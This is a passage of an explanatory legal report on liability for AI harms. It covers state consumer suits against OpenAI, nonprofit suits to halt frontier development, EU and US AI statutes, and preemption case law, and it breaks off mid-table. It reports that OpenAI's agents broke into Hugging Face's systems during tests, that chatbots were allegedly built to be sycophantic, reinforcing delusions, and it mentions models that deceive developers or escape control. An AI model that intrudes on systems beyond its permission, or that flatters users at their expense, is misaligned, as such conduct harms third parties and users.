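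The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation can be wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how a judge counts violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, tens of thousands of them under 13. If a judge counted one violation for each of 20,000 children under 13, the maximum would be $200 million. If a judge counted one for each of two million users, it would be $20 billion. A judge could award far less. A bereaved family would still have to bring its own suit.

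In its more ambitious product liability counts, Florida argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. It includes the risk of human extinction, which it says OpenAI and Altman have acknowledged. That risk is weak evidence of a design defect, because the extinction warnings mostly concern future systems and a jury would be judging the chatbot Floridians used. The claim about teenagers and self-harm is much closer to an ordinary product case.

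In late September Florida also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had announced this a few days before the motion, after incidents involving its own agents, so the motion probably didn't prompt the pause.

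On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which led users to trust it even when it reinforced delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. The suits, brought under consumer protection law, seek civil penalties, damages and changes to the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that some of the states also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from children.

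The states have reason to prefer this approach, since consumer protection suits won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by Platformer. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and all but one of the eight now suing OpenAI are Republicans. OpenAI responded that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and that policy should cover the whole industry. On 4 December, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026) still described the states' claims as allegations.

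Some of the eight states go beyond consumer safety and ask courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. A judge who finds that an advertisement misled parents can order the company to change the advertisement or the product, but it is much less clear how that finding would justify an order about research on a model that no consumer has used.

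### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits want a much broader order, which would bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a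 public nuisance, a theory that states and cities have used against opioid sellers and oil companies with mixed success.

The hacking claim is the easiest to connect to an existing law, because unauthorised access to a computer is already illegal. No general American statute forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that the practice is unfair or a nuisance. California judges can also decline to issue orders under this law that would draw them into complex economic policy, and supervising the research of five companies would be an unusually large task. The nonprofits would reply that no agency is supervising that research.

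Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. VandeHei and Allen had predicted that frank warnings like these would help plaintiffs. The quotations show that the leaders foresaw a danger, but not which precaution a company failed to take.

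The companies had not answered the complaint when Bot Mutiny described it a day later, and no court had ruled on it. A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Developers could face claims from different plaintiffs that they are moving too fast and that they conspired to slow down. Friedman's proposed antitrust exemption for safety cooperation would address the second complaint.

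### Who paid for the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case yet of a developer's own agents harming another company. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the tests and had agreed to nothing. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident was serious, and outside researchers have published accounts of it, so the dispute is mostly about law rather than facts.

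Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI over an intrusion into part of the systems that run its service. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported. There is no public report that OpenAI has provided it. Unless OpenAI or an insurer has paid privately, Hugging Face's shareholders have borne the cost of responding to the intrusion.

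The company would have a plausible claim. California's computer access law lets the owner of a computer recover its losses, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed. Because a statute creates this right, the economic loss rule that defeated the claims of the shops near the gas leak should not apply. The main obstacle is that the law covers only someone who *knowingly* accesses a computer without permission, and OpenAI can argue that none of its staff knew where the agents were going.

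Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September. To establish knowledge, LASST alleges both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that employees or officers caused the access either with actual knowledge or through wilful blindness, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It points to OpenAI's decision to run the tests without its usual cyber safeguards.

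A recent California law stops a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. LASST must still prove that somebody had the knowledge the computer access law requires. Courts can attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer, but they have little experience of doing the same with software, so the argument about wilful blindness may be safer than the argument about the agents' state of mind.

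LASST also has to explain why it can sue, since nobody broke into its computers. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it didn't spend them on the lawsuit itself. That makes LASST's argument reasonable. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

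The group wants an order barring unauthorised access, not damages. If it wins, OpenAI may have to change how it tests its agents, but Hugging Face will receive nothing. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Any fine would not normally go to Hugging Face either.

### What developers have agreed to pay

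The largest known settlement by an AI developer concerned copyright, not safety. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge had ruled in 2025 that training a model on books could be fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled before a jury could set the damages.

Congress lets copyright owners claim up to $150,000 for each work that somebody deliberately infringes, without proving what the copying cost them. Injured people like the machinist have no such sum to claim, and must prove both the cause of their injuries and the cost. The Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* describes authors who opted out in the hope of winning more. One group is suing over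 nearly 500 works, which could bring as much as $75 million. In June 2026 a plaintiffs' announcement carried by Eagle Country still called the settlement "proposed", so the authors may not yet have received all the money.

Contract claims have also got further than most safety claims. Reddit accuses Anthropic of breaking its user agreement by collecting posts to train AI models. In September 2026 a judge let the main claims proceed, according to the National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), but Reddit still has to prove them. The article says the ruling came from a federal court, although the law firm Crowell & Moring reported that a federal judge had sent the case back to state court in March.

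Of the three kinds of systemic harm, diffuse harm has no case. No known suit seeks payment from a developer for jobs lost to automation, or for damage to an election or to public information. Florida comes closest when it alleges that ChatGPT has weakened its users' critical thinking, but that claim concerns identifiable users of one product. The nonprofits and LASST are trying to prevent a catastrophe, and neither seeks compensation for victims of one. Almost all the suits that could make a developer pay for injuries to people concern separate injuries to individuals.

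The table lists what developers have agreed to pay or are known to have paid. Confidential settlements may hide other payments and how much insurers covered.

| Dispute | Known payment | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' copyright claims against Anthropic | $1.5 billion agreed; not clear how much Anthropic has paid | Authors and publishers |
| Garcia and other families against Character Technologies and Google | Settled for a confidential sum | The families |
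| Raine, Wan and other injury suits against OpenAI | None reported | Injured users and bereaved families |
| Mass shooting suits against OpenAI | None reported | Survivors and victims' families |
| Florida's and the eight states' suits against OpenAI | None reported | Mainly the states, with some possible repayment to consumers |
| Hugging Face's request to OpenAI | None reported; it asked for $100 million in computing power | Hugging Face |
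| Suits by LASST and the four nonprofits | None; they want court orders | Nobody |

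## What AI statutes say about who pays

Most plaintiffs in these suits rely on laws written long before chatbots existed. New statutes could reduce what victims have to prove, or protect developers that follow certain rules. The European Union has gone furthest towards making developers pay. California and Illinois have declined to shield developers from lawsuits. But American states' frontier AI laws mainly require disclosure, and their fines are small and go to the state.

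### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member country writes the rules into its own law, and injured people sue in national courts. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. American judges are still deciding case by case whether software is a product. Axios expects the directive to make compensation easier to get when commercial AI software is defective. It also removes countries' option to cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products, a cap that could be as low as €70 million under the old rules.

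If the machinist with the insulin overdose lived in Lyon, he would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. But once he had shown that his claim was plausible, the court could order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests of dosing advice. The court would presume that the model was defective if the developer refused, or if he showed an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. It would then presume causation if the defect typically leads to injuries like his.

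A developer that never ran a study would have nothing to hand over. The directive partly addresses this by letting claimants show only that a defect or a causal link is likely when the technology's complexity makes their case excessively difficult to prove. The developer then has to disprove it.

The machinist could also choose which company to collect from. The home-care company counts as a manufacturer because it built the assistant, and the developer is liable too if its model, a component, made the assistant defective. When both are liable, each owes him the full amount, so it would matter much less if the home-care company had only $150,000 in the bank.

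Developers still have defences. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The judges held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could cite this ruling much as an American one could cite the mushroom guide case, though a newspaper, unlike an AI assistant, is not software. In most countries a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour surprises the people who trained them.

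Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data. A user who became psychotic because of a chatbot could therefore claim, but Hugging Face or a shop that lost customers could not. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, whereas the Future of Life Institute's model bill would make frontier developers liable even for models they give away.

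A companion proposal might have helped some of the businesses that the directive leaves out. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove carelessness under each country's ordinary liability law. Companies can also sue under that law, which in France, for example, can cover purely financial loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

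The EU's AI Act relies on fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider could face such a fine for failing to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks. The fines would normally go into the EU's budget. The Act gives victims no right to damages, although a breach might help them prove a defect under the directive.

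### Disclosure laws in the American states

California came close to much larger penalties in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state seek penalties if a developer's violation caused harm. For a first violation, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and a year later signed a milder one, SB 53.

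SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report certain critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers must also follow the framework they publish. Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation, and victims get none of the money.

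The law is also narrow. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, according to the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces. Separate chatbot injuries would not count, however many people they harmed in total. A loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. In September Newsom ordered officials to advise him on extending the reporting duty to loss-of-control events, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

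AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It sets no fine, but it does more for victims than SB 53. Defendants can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved causation, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else shares the blame.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before it became law. The attorney general can enforce the act from January 2027, but victims cannot sue under it. Illinois SB 315 requires annual outside audits but doesn't let victims sue either, so an injured person in any of the three states still needs to bring an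 ordinary negligence or product liability suit.

Some narrower laws offer victims more. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots let people injured by a violation sue the operator for the greater of their actual loss and $1,000 per violation. In September 2026 Newsom signed another, SB 1119, inspired by Adam Raine's death. It requires chatbot operators to commission independent child safety audits and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* warns that companies that ignore it face significant civil liability. A law he signed the same day exposes large social media companies to penalties of up to $1 million per child if their negligence harms children, according to the Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026).

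Newsom also signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The law would not compensate workers replaced by software.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California considered protecting developers as well. SB 813 began as a plan for private organisations to certify models. The March 2025 version offered civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Under another early version, described in the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

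Neither protection remained in the law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law requires a state agency to set criteria for approving expert auditors, but developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

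Under the March 2025 version, the machinist could have lost his claim against a certified developer no matter how careless it had been. Under the final law, the developer can show the jury a clean audit, and the machinist can reply that the auditors never tested insulin doses. Mondaq's article on the auditors suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the machinist if it found the fault and the developer did nothing. A developer that fears this can choose not to be audited.

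The final law bars an approved auditor's fee from depending on its findings, which reduces one danger of audits that developers pay for. But a passed audit may prove less than the bill's sponsors once hoped, because amendments removed a planned state commission and the requirement that the state develop minimum standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those amendments in August.

### Proposals in Washington

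The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not provide for any payments. President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page commitment to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it creates no legal duty or penalty and that no agency supervises it. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

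A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it might face a deception claim. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing the next day that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices against AI companies, and that state tort law could be used against them too. But the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It can order the company to stop, and the company faces penalties if it disobeys.

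Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired that hearing and used it to promote his own bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it by 1 October (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would extend the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. State and federal attorneys general could seek court orders to stop violations (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

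Hawley's bill is closer to negligence than to strict liability, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, although he describes his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm wanted Congress to adopt strict liability. He also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human defendants (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

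The bill could still change the outcome of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Companies can already sue hackers under the federal hacking law for the cost of investigating an intrusion, even if it caused no physical damage. However, the law bars suits over the negligent design of software. Unless Congress changed that provision too, developers would probably cite it against any victim who sued them for weak safeguards.

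The machinist would get nothing from a hacking bill but would do better under the AI LEAD Act, which Sen. Josh Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025. It would class AI systems as products so that victims could bring product liability claims, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The outline on Congress.wiki shows separate sections on developers and deployers, a federal right to sue, and limits on contract terms that restrict liability. Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat also circulated a draft on 7 October to make suing developers easier. None of these proposals is law.

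Other politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so only Congress or a judge can override one.

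The House's ban would have exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, so it probably would have blocked SB 53 and AB 316 but not ordinary negligence suits. Victims receive none of the money from SB 53's fines, but without the law they could have lost the published frameworks and incident reports that help them prove carelessness.

### Fines after a $10 billion disaster

In a hypothetical case, a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion releases a model without running the tests promised in its published framework. Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals and factories, causing $10 billion in losses: $2 billion from injuries, $1 billion from damage to people's homes and belongings, $3 billion from damage to business property and $4 billion from lost trade. The table applies each regime to the whole loss, as if the disaster had happened entirely within that regime's territory.

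| Regime | Who can enforce it | Largest fine | Most that victims receive | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | $1.2 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals | None | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Nothing | $10 billion |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Nothing | $10 billion |
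| White House accord | Nobody | None | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (not law) | Prosecutors, attorneys general and probably victims | Perhaps $20 billion | Perhaps $10 billion | Perhaps nothing |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of the developer's revenue. If the attorney general proved that the developer had broken 20 separate promises in its framework, the maximum would rise to $20 million, or 0.2% of the damage. The European fine is large enough to influence a developer's decisions, but it would not compensate the victims.

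The figures for the Hawley–Murphy bill assume that the ordinary federal rules for crimes would apply. Those rules allow a fine of up to twice the victims' loss but bar a judge from setting a fine so high that the defendant cannot repay its victims. Prosecutors would first have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had committed a crime.

American victims could also sue for negligence, regardless of any fines. If they proved carelessness and causation, they could recover up to $6 billion, twice the directive's figure, because negligence law also covers business property. The businesses, and any insurers that had agreed to cover it, would bear the remaining $4 billion of lost trade.

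## Whether a regulator's approval protects a maker from lawsuits

No American law requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before it releases an AI model. Companies that make prescription drugs, high-risk medical devices and pesticides do need approval. When one of their products injures somebody, they often argue that the approval should protect them from paying damages, and the Supreme Court has ruled differently for different products.

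The weaker form of the argument is the *compliance defence*, in which a company tells the jury that it met the government's standards and so took reasonable care. In most states the jury can weigh that evidence and still find the company liable. A few legislatures have given compliance more weight. Michigan barred most product liability suits over FDA-approved drugs from 1995 until lawmakers repealed the rule in 2023. Bayer, which owns the weedkiller maker Monsanto, has asked state legislatures around the country to give approved pesticide labels similar protection, but most of the bills stalled, according to the legal commentary site Balls & Strikes.

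*Preemption* protects a company much more. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and because the right to sue over an injury usually comes from state law, a federal rule can remove it. A company that wins on preemption owes nothing on the claim, even if a jury would have found it careless. Congress sometimes writes the override into a statute. Where it has not, judges can infer one if the company could not have obeyed both federal and state law.

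### Two patients with the same prescription

Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. A slow drip would have removed almost all of the risk. The FDA-approved label mentioned gangrene but did not specifically warn against injecting the drug directly into a vein. Levine settled with the clinic and the assistant, then sued Wyeth. The jury set her damages at $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for the settlement.

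In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued before the Supreme Court that it could not have changed the label without breaking federal law. Six of the nine justices disagreed. FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning immediately and ask for approval afterwards, and there was no sign that the agency would have refused. Congress had also left manufacturers responsible for their own labels. Wyeth therefore had to pay. If it had won, Levine and her health insurer would have borne any costs the settlement did not cover.

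Makers of generic drugs do not have that freedom, because federal law requires a generic's label to match the brand's. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took metoclopramide, a generic version of the stomach drug Reglan, for several years, and both developed tardive dyskinesia, an often permanent disorder that causes involuntary movements. They argued that the label should have warned them more strongly about long-term use. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that federal law barred their claims. The Court reasoned that a generic maker that wanted a new warning had to ask the FDA to ask the brand-name maker to add it, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson later summarized in her dissent in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a Supreme Court case about weedkiller.

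Karen Bartlett tried to avoid the problem by suing over the drug itself instead of its label. In 2004 she took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and had a reaction that destroyed the skin on about 60% of her body and left her nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury awarded her $21 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award 5 to 4 in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), because the maker could not lawfully change the drug's chemistry or label. A lower court had reasoned that the maker could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling the drug. The majority rejected this because makers could then almost never claim that obeying both was impossible. Under the majority's reasoning, a licensed AI developer might not have to consider holding a model back, the precaution Weil values most.

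Suppose two patients have the same prescription and suffer the same injury, which costs each of them $1 million in hospital bills and lost wages, as the machinist's overdose did. One receives the brand-name drug and proves that its label was inadequate. The maker or its insurer pays the $1 million, part of which goes to her lawyer. The other receives the generic and cannot sue its maker over the label. Her health insurer pays the hospital, and she bears the lost wages herself.

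Most courts won't let the second patient sue the brand-name maker either, because it did not sell her the pills, although California's highest court has allowed such claims. She could sue her doctor for carelessness, or the generic maker if it failed to copy a stronger warning already on the brand's label. Her position is the usual one, since pharmacists fill about nine in ten American prescriptions with generics. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own labels, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

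A brand-name maker can still win on preemption if it proves that the FDA would have rejected the warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), more than 500 people said that Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had caused their thigh bones to break. In 2008 Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures", and the FDA turned it down. After further study, the agency ordered a warning about unusual thigh fractures. Merck argued that the earlier refusal showed it could not have warned the patients in time.

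The Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides what the FDA would have done. It also set a demanding test, requiring the maker to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told it the warning would not be approved. In 2024 a federal appeals court decided that Merck had not met the test, so the patients could continue their lawsuits, some of which were filed more than a decade earlier.

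### The catheter that had its own approval

Medical devices come under a different statute. After thousands of women sued over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to infections and deaths, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The law forbids states to impose device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones.

The Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) arose from an operation on Charles Riegel soon after he had a heart attack. His doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter, although its label advised against this in arteries like his. The doctor inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its limit of 8, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

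The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, a review that took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Medtronic then needed the agency's permission for any change that affected safety. The justices ruled 8 to 1 that the approved specifications were federal requirements, and that a jury's finding that the catheter should have been safer would have added a state requirement, which federal law barred. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability, breach of warranty and negligence in design, testing and labelling among the barred claims. Medtronic owed nothing, and the Riegels and their insurers bore the cost. A jury might have blamed the doctor anyway, but the ruling also applies to patients whose doctors follow the label.

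Most medical devices do not go through premarket approval, the FDA's fuller review. In 2005 the agency approved 32 devices that way and cleared 3,148 others because they were substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that this quicker process did not block lawsuits, since the agency checked only that a device resembled an older one. Manufacturers therefore gain protection from lawsuits by going through the fuller review. That arrangement makes sense for safety, but patients benefit less from it, because those hurt by approved devices have no compensation fund like the one for people injured by vaccines.

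### Roundup and the EPA's label

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years before he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. In 2023 a St. Louis jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The jury rejected his other claims, for defective design and negligence, according to the Federalist Society's summary.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve a pesticide's label before the product goes on sale. Since 1991 the agency has maintained that glyphosate, Roundup's traditional active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree, though the World Health Organization's cancer agency has doubts. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's latest decision on glyphosate.

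The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" those under federal law. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that this clause blocked Durnell's claim. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved, so a jury that demanded a cancer warning was adding a requirement. He called *Riegel* "dispositive" because the clauses for devices and pesticides are nearly identical and each agency reviews a product's label before sale. Durnell had argued that Missouri law and federal law both demand only adequate warnings. Kavanaugh replied that this argument left out the EPA's decision about what an adequate Roundup label contains.

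Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, relied on another part of the statute, under which the EPA's registration of a pesticide is not a defence to violating the statute. The law prohibits selling a pesticide without the warnings needed to protect health, so in her view an approved label could still be illegal, and a state could award damages for the same omission. In 1999, for example, the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn that the container might leak. The agency soon decided that the product could leak onto users who followed the directions, and fined Monsanto.

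Kavanaugh answered that the provision covers only the EPA's own enforcement, and that the government had told the Court it does not penalise companies for using approved labels. The leak case makes that assurance harder to accept. Jackson also found at least six occasions when the EPA had let companies, including a Bayer subsidiary, add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval. Her evidence weakens the claim that Monsanto could not have warned anyone. The majority answered that even if Monsanto could have added the warning voluntarily, federal law did not require it, so a state could not require it either.

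Durnell lost his award and had already lost his other claims, so he and his insurers bear the cost of his illness. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), by the law professor Michael Herz, Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims from other Roundup users before the ruling for about $11 billion, or roughly $110,000 each. About 65,000 suits were pending in state courts and 4,000 in federal courts in July, and a judge had given preliminary approval to a further $7.25 billion settlement. The people still suing have much less bargaining power than those who settled earlier.

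Plaintiffs can still bring some claims that do not depend on the label, including defective design, negligent testing, fraud and breach of warranty, according to the National Law Review. But design claims may also be blocked. A company cannot sell a pesticide whose composition differs from the one it registered, so Monsanto could use the argument that defeated Karen Bartlett.

The law firm Dechert expects the ruling to help makers of non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because the Court cited similar clauses in the statutes that cover them. Herz thinks the decision rested on one provision of one statute and will have little effect beyond pesticides. The other statutes partly support his view. The clauses on non-prescription drugs and cosmetics come with another that leaves product liability law unaffected, so an injured customer can still sue. The FDA also does not approve cosmetics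 labels before sale. Meat and poultry are closer to pesticides, because the Agriculture Department approves many of their labels.

### Expert judgment and late discoveries

Companies value preemption because it gives them one set of rules. Without it, a Missouri jury could demand a cancer warning that an Oregon jury considered unnecessary, and Monsanto would have to print different labels or use the strictest one everywhere. Kavanaugh added that it would be unfair to punish a company for using a label the government had required.

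Supporters also trust regulators more than juries to weigh a product's risks against its benefits. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in his dissent in Levine's case that juries see only the "tragic accident", while the FDA takes a longer view, according to KFF Health News' *Supreme Court Rules Against Wyeth in Pre-Emption Case*. Levine's jury saw a musician who had lost an arm, but not the patients whose nausea the drug had relieved. An unnecessary warning can also do harm if it frightens people away from a useful medicine or obscures more important ones.

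This argument is strongest when the agency has studied the danger. The EPA had repeatedly examined whether glyphosate causes cancer, but the FDA had given little attention to injecting Phenergan straight into a vein. In 1988 Wyeth sent the FDA a revised warning about arterial injury, which the agency had suggested. The FDA did not reply until 1996, when it told the company to keep the old wording. By the time of the trial there was evidence of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s. The FDA required a prominent boxed warning in September 2009, six months after the Supreme Court ruled for Levine and 54 years after the agency first approved the injection.

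Some delay in finding rare injuries is unavoidable, because trials are too small to reveal them. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing a single case. Once a million people take it, about 100 will be injured. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public safety notice. For half of those drugs, the first of these actions came more than four years after approval.

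These figures show that approval is a poor guarantee of safety, but they don't show that lawsuits find dangers sooner than regulators do. Many of the later warnings came from FDA monitoring and from reports that companies must file. Kavanaugh made a similar point about pesticides, saying that manufacturers have to report new evidence of harm, anyone can petition the EPA to change a label, and a court can review the agency's answer. Jackson, like Sharkey, thought lawsuits still help by keeping manufacturers on the lookout for injuries, and the agency depends heavily on what manufacturers tell it.

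Even a regulator that acts promptly does not compensate people already hurt. If the EPA ordered a cancer warning tomorrow, gardeners could then decide whether to use the weedkiller, but Durnell would still receive nothing. The case for preemption therefore has to be either that the agency's decision was good enough or that the injured can be paid some other way.

### What a licence for AI models would do

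Developers now facing lawsuits cannot make Monsanto's argument, because no federal agency has approved their models and the White House accord is not legally binding. Developers can still raise the compliance defence, for example by citing a clean audit under California's SB 813.

That would change if Congress created a licensing system like the one Sharkey proposes. Suppose an agency had tested the model behind the home-care company's assistant, including its dosing advice, and approved it before the machinist's overdose. Whether he could recover his $1 million from the developer would then depend largely on how Congress wrote the law.

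| Clause in the licensing law | Existing example | Could the machinist sue the developer? | Who would bear the loss |
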